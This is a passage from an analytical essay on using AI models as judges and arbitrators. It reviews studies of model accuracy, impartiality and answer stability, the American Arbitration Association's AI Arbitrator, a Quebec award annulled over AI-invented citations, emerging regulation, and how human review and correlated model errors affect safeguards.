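In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 each version of the same file 25 times. GPT-5 applied the correct law in all 200 runs, and still did so when told it was taking part in an experiment. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92%, GPT-4o 90%, o4-mini 79% and Llama 4 Maverick 75%.

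Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 scored 50%, slightly below the judges. GPT-4.1 always chose the law of the state where both friends lived, so it was right every time in South Dakota and wrong every time in Wyoming.

### Following the law and ignoring sympathy

The models' scores in the car case measure accuracy against the answers set by the study's design, not impartiality. Neither the judges nor any of the eight models showed a sympathy effect. Changing which party was sympathetic made no clear difference to GPT-4.1's verdicts, even though half of them were wrong.

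The war-crimes appeal gives some evidence that more capable models are also more impartial. Gemini 3 Pro made no mistakes in the car case and passed the swap test in the appeal. The two models that did worst in the car case, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1, both favoured the sympathetic defendant in at least one setting of the appeal. But GPT-4o also passed, and the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in one setting.

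The perfect scores also depend on what counts as correct. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard has only one right answer. Judges applying it must consider where the injury and the conduct that caused it took place, where the parties lived, and where their relationship was centred. If we count only the Wyoming versions, which have a clearer rule, ten of the 13 judges followed the law. GPT-5 still did better on those versions, but by 23 percentage points instead of 48.

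Some judges may have departed from the answer the study treated as correct because they thought a cap on damages was unjust. Nebraska law was correct for only 54% of the judges, but 69% chose it. In a summary of the study, Spamann and Klerman (2023) also report some bias in favour of the injured party. Two judges in Wyoming openly relied on a public policy exception to avoid the cap.

Many of the other departures look like mistakes. Rodgers moved to another state after the accident, but the South Dakota test concerns where people lived when it happened. Of the 26 judges who departed from the design's answer in South Dakota, 14 relied on the fact that the two friends now live in different states. Dislike of the cap might explain some of these mistakes, but probably not those of the five judges who ended up applying it.

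### Whether a better judge would sometimes depart from the rule

A legal realist can accept all these figures and still prefer the human judges, because rules sometimes produce results that almost nobody wants, and a judge who bends them can help the law develop and keep public support. Posner and Saran think that if this is right, a perfectly formalist AI judge could endanger the rule of law. They leave open whether models that make fewer legal errors are becoming better or worse judges.

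In their paper on the war-crimes appeal, they argue more firmly that GPT-4o probably judged worse than the professionals, because it decided like students and few people think students are better judges. But experience could improve a judge's work overall and still make her more open to sympathy. It may also help judges resist some influences and not others, since Kahan found that judges resisted political bias better than law students did.

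The realist defence is stronger for judges who disliked the cap than for judges who sympathised with Horvat. A judge who thinks every badly injured person deserves full compensation can apply that view to paramedics and drug dealers alike. Her verdicts may depart from the law, but they would stay the same if the parties were swapped. A judge who reverses a conviction because the defendant is likeable gives him something she would deny a less likeable man who had done the same thing. Horvat's remorse is arguably evidence of what he intended, but none of the judges gave that reason.

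Posner and Saran also discuss a study of bail in New York, where the law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would flee. A statistical model predicted that risk better than the judges, and using it could have cut jailing by 42% without increasing crime. Formalists can see this as proof that judges should follow the statute. Realists can reply that judges were right to consider public safety too, even though the legislature had left it out.

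For now, Posner and Saran can imagine AI deciding low-stakes disputes where a rule applies mechanically and most people accept the result, with human judges able to review its decisions.

Even a dispute of that kind may require abilities that these experiments didn't test. Both experiments gave the decision-maker a file in which someone else had already established the facts. In the roof dispute, much of the judge's work would be deciding whether to believe the homeowner or the builder. The human judges also had less than an hour and worked without the clerks and colleagues who would normally help them.

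### Repeated questions and disputed law

Neither of Posner and Saran's papers reports how confident the judges or models were. Asking a model the same question repeatedly gives a rough measure of its confidence. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, did this with summaries of 500 American appeals in which one judge had dissented. They asked each of three models every question 20 times, with randomness set as low as possible, and called a model unstable on a question if its 20 answers were not all the same.

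| Model | Questions with unstable answers | Answers agreeing with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 43% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 46% |

A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers and found nothing unsound in either answer. The models had given the arguments different weight each time. This might not reassure a losing party, because the same model could have ruled the other way if the court had run it again.

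Stable answers can also mislead. If we measure confidence by agreement between runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was completely confident on almost nine questions in ten, but it agreed with the courts only slightly more often than chance. Qualified judges disagreed about every case, so the courts' majority decisions aren't a perfect answer key, but that disagreement is also a reason for a model to be less than certain.

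These models are now old. OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason before answering, was unstable on 14 of 50 questions, which suggests it was more stable than GPT-4o. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro never gave contradictory answers in the car case, but the case as designed had a fairly clear answer. Testing them on the 500 divided appeals would show whether newer models are also more stable on disputed law.

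A model's reasoning may not show which of its verdicts to doubt. *Judge AI* and *Silicon Formalism* both describe coherent opinions, but *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found almost no link between thorough reasoning and correct predictions in cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Human readers scored 60 answers for how comprehensive their reasoning was, and those scores had a correlation of only 0.08 with whether the model had correctly predicted the court's decision.

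Where the law is unclear, models may also agree with one another more than people do. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 models graded the same Thai law essays. On points that the grading rules left open, the examiners split between two reasonable readings. The models overwhelmingly adopted the majority's reading, and none adopted the minority's, regardless of how capable the model was. A student whose answer depended on the minority reading would therefore have had a chance only with a human examiner, though grading essays isn't the same as deciding cases.

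Disputed law also gives lawyers more room to influence the result. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tests this on 15 appeals that divided judges in the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. In this swap test of the advocate's skill, stronger and weaker models write the arguments for each side, and other models decide. Suttle and Lillis argue that a good judge must be open to persuasion but shouldn't simply favour the party with the better advocate.

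They cite earlier research, mostly on questions outside the law, in which larger models and reasoning models were harder to persuade. In court, that resistance could protect a homeowner who can't afford a good lawyer. It could also mean the model had in effect settled on an answer before it read either side's arguments.

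## Handing real disputes and moral questions to AI

Parties to an American construction dispute can now ask an AI program to draft the decision. The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit, launched the program in November 2025 and calls it the AI Arbitrator. In arbitration, the parties agree to accept a private arbitrator's decision, called an award, instead of going to court. The program handles only two-party cases that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone, without a hearing, and both sides must agree to use it.

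Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), the claimant pays $2,500, and each side sends in its arguments and evidence, usually with ten business days for each submission. The program summarises the submissions, and the parties can comment on the summaries. The program then drafts an award with brief reasons. A human arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing it. The program picks this arbitrator from the association's roster, but the association will replace anyone a party objects to for bias or a similar reason.

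Under the rules, both parties consent to let the program make a "preliminary decision". The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page describes the program more modestly, as a tool for analysis and summaries, and says that only the human arbitrator decides the case. But the arbitrator reads the program's analysis of the key issues and then its proposed award. The parties see neither, so they can't tell how much the arbitrator changed.

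The draft may influence the arbitrator more than she realises. A lawyer's settlement demand affected judges' awards even though the judges were supposed to ignore it, and an arbitrator is supposed to take the draft seriously. She could protect herself by writing down a provisional award before she opens the draft, but the rules don't require this.

The association's published results put the savings at 20–25% of the time and 35–45% of the cost. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, from October 2025, before the launch, gave nearly the same figures and attributed them to early testing. The association also told a reporter that cases could take 30–45 days instead of 60–75, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026). That would save 40–50% of the time, about twice the other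 estimate. None of these figures measures accuracy, calibration or impartiality. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the program had still not issued an award by March 2026, partly because both sides must consent.

The association trained the program on its own past construction awards. According to a newspaper report quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 574* (2026), it used more than 1,500 awards, and the program was meant to predict how a human would have ruled. If past arbitrators tended to favour large contractors, a program that predicted their rulings perfectly would do the same.

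Courts have delegated less to AI. The committee reports that the Los Angeles County Superior Court is testing an AI clerk for judges, which combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and that at least nine other states have pilot projects.

### The Quebec ruling and the new rules

The first known annulment of an arbitration award for over-reliance on AI involved a human arbitrator who had used an AI tool. Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026) names him as Michel Jeanniot, who in August 2025 ruled for a health authority in its dispute with a clinic. The clinic's lawyers then looked up his sources. Gluckstein's *An Algorithm Is Not an Arbitrator* recounts that three of Jeanniot's case citations, the only legal authorities he had given for his own reasoning, led to completely different judgments.

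Justice Martin Sheehan of the Superior Court of Quebec annulled the award on 22 April 2026 and told the parties to choose a new arbitrator, but he did not forbid arbitrators to use AI. According to Mondaq, he considered the kind of breach, whether it affected the integrity of the proceedings, and its effect on the award. Because the invented sources were central to the reasoning, he concluded that the arbitrator had "delegated part of his decision-making power" (quoted in Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, 2026, *When AI Hallucinates the Law*). *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, on the Kluwer Arbitration Blog, reports that he held decision-makers to stricter duties than lawyers when they use AI, since a decision's legitimacy rests on the decision-maker's own reasoning.

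The invented citations exposed the arbitrator. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect too much reliance on AI without such obvious mistakes. An arbitrator who copied the reasoning of a better model would cite real cases, leaving the losing side no fake citations to find. As models improve, courts will therefore catch fewer arbitrators who have stopped thinking for themselves, even if there are more of them.

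India's Supreme Court published draft rules for AI in courts on 3 June 2026. The 57 regulations, described in Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Beyond the Courtroom*, would require AI to stay "strictly subservient to human judgment" and make only the human decision-maker accountable. A month later, the Court condemned two company-law tribunals for treating material invented by AI as precedent.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes AI as high-risk if it helps a judicial authority interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, or if it is used in a similar way in arbitration. High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must manage risks, keep records and design the systems so that people can oversee them and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them. According to the Act's preamble, humans must still make the final decisions, and routine tasks such as removing names from judgments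 are exempt. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

California has gone further. A law enacted on 30 September 2026 prohibits arbitrators from delegating "any part" of their decision-making to generative AI, according to CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026). The American Arbitration Association opposed the bill. The law firm Reed Smith argued in *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys, arbitrators* (2026) that an earlier version would have kept the AI Arbitrator out of arbitration in California. Whether the final law does so may depend on whether drafting an award is part of deciding the case. The association's position is harder to defend because its own rules call the AI Arbitrator's work a preliminary decision. But the law may be open to challenge. The law professor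 David Horton told Bloomberg Government that a categorical state ban could conflict with federal arbitration law.

### A moral adviser that starts from the user's values

The philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu (2018), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, proposed a different role for AI. A person would tell the program which moral principles and values matter to her. The program would collect the relevant facts, apply her principles and recommend what to do. It would do this faster and more consistently than she could, but she would make the decision herself.

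A woman choosing between a care home and home care for her father might tell the adviser that his independence matters most to her, followed by her children's needs. The adviser could compare local homes and point out that her first choice would isolate him. It might also notice that she gave independence much less weight when she advised her sister last year.

Giubilini and Savulescu modelled the adviser on Firth's ideal observer. The adviser would be disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but it would not apply one standard to everyone, because its advice would depend on the user's values. This makes it unsuitable as a judge. If the homeowner and the builder each consulted their own adviser about the leaking roof, one might recommend full compensation and the other none, and neither would have made a mistake. A court that used such a program would first have to choose whose values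 to enter.

Giubilini and Savulescu argued that their adviser would increase people's autonomy by helping them act on their own principles. Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers objected in 2020 that the user would be too passive, since she states her values and then waits for an answer. They preferred a program that questions her, as Socrates did, and leaves her to reach the conclusion. The adviser would probably increase autonomy for someone who knows what she values and lacks only facts or time, but someone unsure of her values would get more from the questions.

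A user may also have bad values, and a consistent adviser would help a cruel person to be cruel more efficiently. Developers could build in limits, but the advice would then partly reflect their values instead of only the user's. A user could also adjust her stated principles until the adviser recommended what she already wanted to do. A program that kept a record of her earlier answers could at least show her that she had done this.

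The proposal relies on people weighing the advice and then deciding for themselves. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) tested this with the trolley problem. ChatGPT sometimes argued for sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes against it. Participants' judgments moved towards whichever advice they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and most said they would have made the same judgment without it. The chatbot was an early one and had no information about the participants' values, so the study did not test the adviser Giubilini and Savulescu described. But it shows that leaving a decision to a person does not guarantee that they will make it independently, which is also a concern for arbitrators who review drafts.

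### When a person should check a verdict

Human review can change which of two judges a court should prefer. Suppose judges A and B each decide 1,000 cases, and a person checks the ones they mark as doubtful.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 1,000 cases | 200 | 80 |
| Errors marked as doubtful | 150 | 10 |
| Errors left if the reviewer corrects every marked one | 50 | 70 |

B is a much better judge than A without review, but A is better when the marked cases are reviewed perfectly, because she knows where most of her mistakes are.

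A ends up with fewer errors than B only if the reviewer corrects more than 6/7, or about 86%, of the marked errors. If she corrects a share r of them, A is left with 200 − 150r errors and B with 80 − 10r. A reviewer who usually approves what she is shown could easily correct less than 86%.

A also uses far more of the reviewer's time. If half the cases each judge marks are errors, A sends 300 cases for review and B sends 20. The court could spend the other 280 reviews on a random sample of the 980 cases B did not mark. Those 980 cases contain 70 errors, and the sample should catch about 20 of them. B would then have about 50 errors left, the same as A, after the same number of reviews. Any method that picked out B's errors better than chance would leave B with fewer errors than A.

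A court that uses an accurate but overconfident judge should therefore review some cases even when the judge expresses no doubt. It could do so when the verdict changes on a second run, when another model disagrees, or when a mistake would make somebody lose their home. It should also review some confident verdicts at random. Otherwise it won't learn how often they are wrong or whether its other criteria select the right cases for review.

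### The same mistake in a thousand cases

A single model can decide far more cases than any human judge, so an error in the model can affect many more cases. Suppose 1,000 roofing contracts contain the same unclear clause. A hundred human judges decide ten of the cases each. Each judge has a 10% chance of misreading the clause, and a judge who misreads it gets all ten cases wrong. On average the judges get 100 cases wrong, and the total will usually be between about 70 and 130. A model with only a 5% chance of misreading the clause gets 50 wrong on average, but if it reads the clause the same way every time, the actual total will be either zero or 1,000.

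The human judges' mistakes would also partly cancel out. Some would misread the clause in favour of homeowners and others in favour of builders, so neither group would lose as a whole, although each person who wrongly lost would be no better off. A higher court could also see from their conflicting verdicts that the clause was causing trouble, which it could not see from a thousand identical ones. But once someone found the model's mistake, a single correction could fix every later case, whereas a hundred judges would each have to learn of the correction.

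Using several models would help less if they made the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random picks among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable.

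These results may exaggerate the danger. The questions that strong models still get wrong tend to be deceptive, and might fool human experts in the same way. Some answer keys also contain mistakes, and on those questions two good models will both be marked wrong for giving the right answer. But the pattern fits the Thai law essays, where the models agreed with one another more than the human examiners did.

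A second model is a better check on the first when the two share fewer errors. Suppose judge B is a model, and a second model also gets 80 of the 1,000 cases wrong. If each case has two possible verdicts and the models share 40 errors, they disagree in 80 cases. A person who reviewed those 80 could correct 40 of B's errors, leaving 40, which is fewer than judge A's 50. If the models shared 60 errors, they would disagree in only 40 cases, and 60 of B's errors would remain. A court should therefore choose a second model that makes different mistakes from the first, even if another candidate is slightly more accurate. A model from another company also can't favour B's answers for being its own, though it may still prefer answers written in a style similar to its own.

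### How much the other safeguards protect

A court could run a swap test on an AI judge in every case, at little cost, by changing the parties' identities and checking whether the verdict changes. If it does, the court could send the case to a person. This test would catch favouritism but not a misreading of a contract.

Withholding irrelevant facts protects the parties without relying on the judge to ignore them. Under the association's rules, the AI Arbitrator and the human arbitrator consider only what the parties submit. This keeps out outside rumours, but a homeowner could still mention the builder's religion or settlement offer. A separate person or program could remove such details before the judge reads the file. The parties would need a chance to object, because a fact that looks irrelevant may matter. For example, the builder's religion would be relevant if the contract gave him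 time off for religious holidays.

Courts could also score a judge's past verdicts, but they would need to know the right answers. Comparing a program's verdicts with old awards shows only how well it imitates arbitrators. In some construction cases, a court could instead have an engineer open up the roof after the verdict to find out why it leaked. Inspecting a random sample of such cases would measure the program's accuracy and, if it had recorded its confidence as a number, its calibration. Inspections would not work for questions such as how much to award for a month of damp bedrooms.

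An appeal to a person can correct a mistake only if the losing side recognises the mistake and can afford to appeal. The clinic's lawyers in Quebec found the mistake by looking up the citations. Users of the AI Arbitrator have ten business days to ask for corrections of clerical or arithmetical errors, but the arbitrator can't change her decision on the claims themselves. American courts can overturn an award for reasons such as misconduct or bias, but they generally can't examine the arbitrator's reasoning. A party who receives a well-written but mistaken award therefore has little chance of getting it changed, so safeguards have to catch mistakes before the award is final.

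### Cheaper justice and an accountable human

For many people, the alternative to an AI decision is a slow and expensive human one, or no decision at all. The American Arbitration Association's *Faster. Better. Smarter* reports that smaller companies and people without lawyers account for nearly 40% of the commercial and construction cases. A homeowner who is owed $8,000 can't sensibly spend $10,000 to recover it. She might reasonably accept a slightly higher risk of error in return for a decision she can afford. But parties like her are also the least likely to notice a subtle mistake in the award.

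Human judges are not reliably impartial either. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that Colombians seeking asylum in Miami had a 5% chance of success before one immigration judge and an 88% chance before another. Differences between the cases are unlikely to explain a gap that wide. Models also do well where the law is clear, as GPT-5 did on a test case that federal judges got right only about half the time. If a model makes fewer mistakes and treats the parties more equally, insisting on a human judge means more people will lose cases they should have won.

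Supporters of human judges can accept all this and still argue that accuracy is not enough. They think someone who could lose their house or liberty in court is owed a decision by a person who understood the case and can answer for it. The Quebec judgment relies on this idea. Fake citations made the award unreliable, but the court also objected that the arbitrator had not done the reasoning himself. On this view, the award would have been defective even if the AI tool had reached the right result.

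Many people share the intuition, though it may be less fixed than it seems. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), found that people considered proceedings less fair when the judge was an AI. Giving the parties a hearing and making the AI's decision easier to understand reduced the gap. Familiarity may also matter. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports a survey in which arbitration professionals who regularly used AI trusted it significantly more than those who did not. But people who trust AI may use it more for that reason, and a judge's popularity doesn't show that the judge is just.

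A human signature provides only some kinds of accountability. The American Arbitration Association promises that accountability for an AI-assisted award "stays human", but under its rules nobody can sue the arbitrator over the award or call her to testify about it. Ordinary judges and arbitrators have similar protection, for the good reason that losing parties would otherwise sue them constantly. The remaining accountability comes from a named person who has read the evidence, would have refused to sign a bad draft, and can lose her place on the roster if she is careless.

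The association could test whether its arbitrators do this. It could publish how often they change the outcome of a draft, without revealing confidential details of any case. If they almost never did, either the drafts would be excellent or the arbitrators would be approving them too easily. To find out which, the association could occasionally give arbitrators practice files whose drafts contain a serious mistake, and count how many arbitrators sign them.
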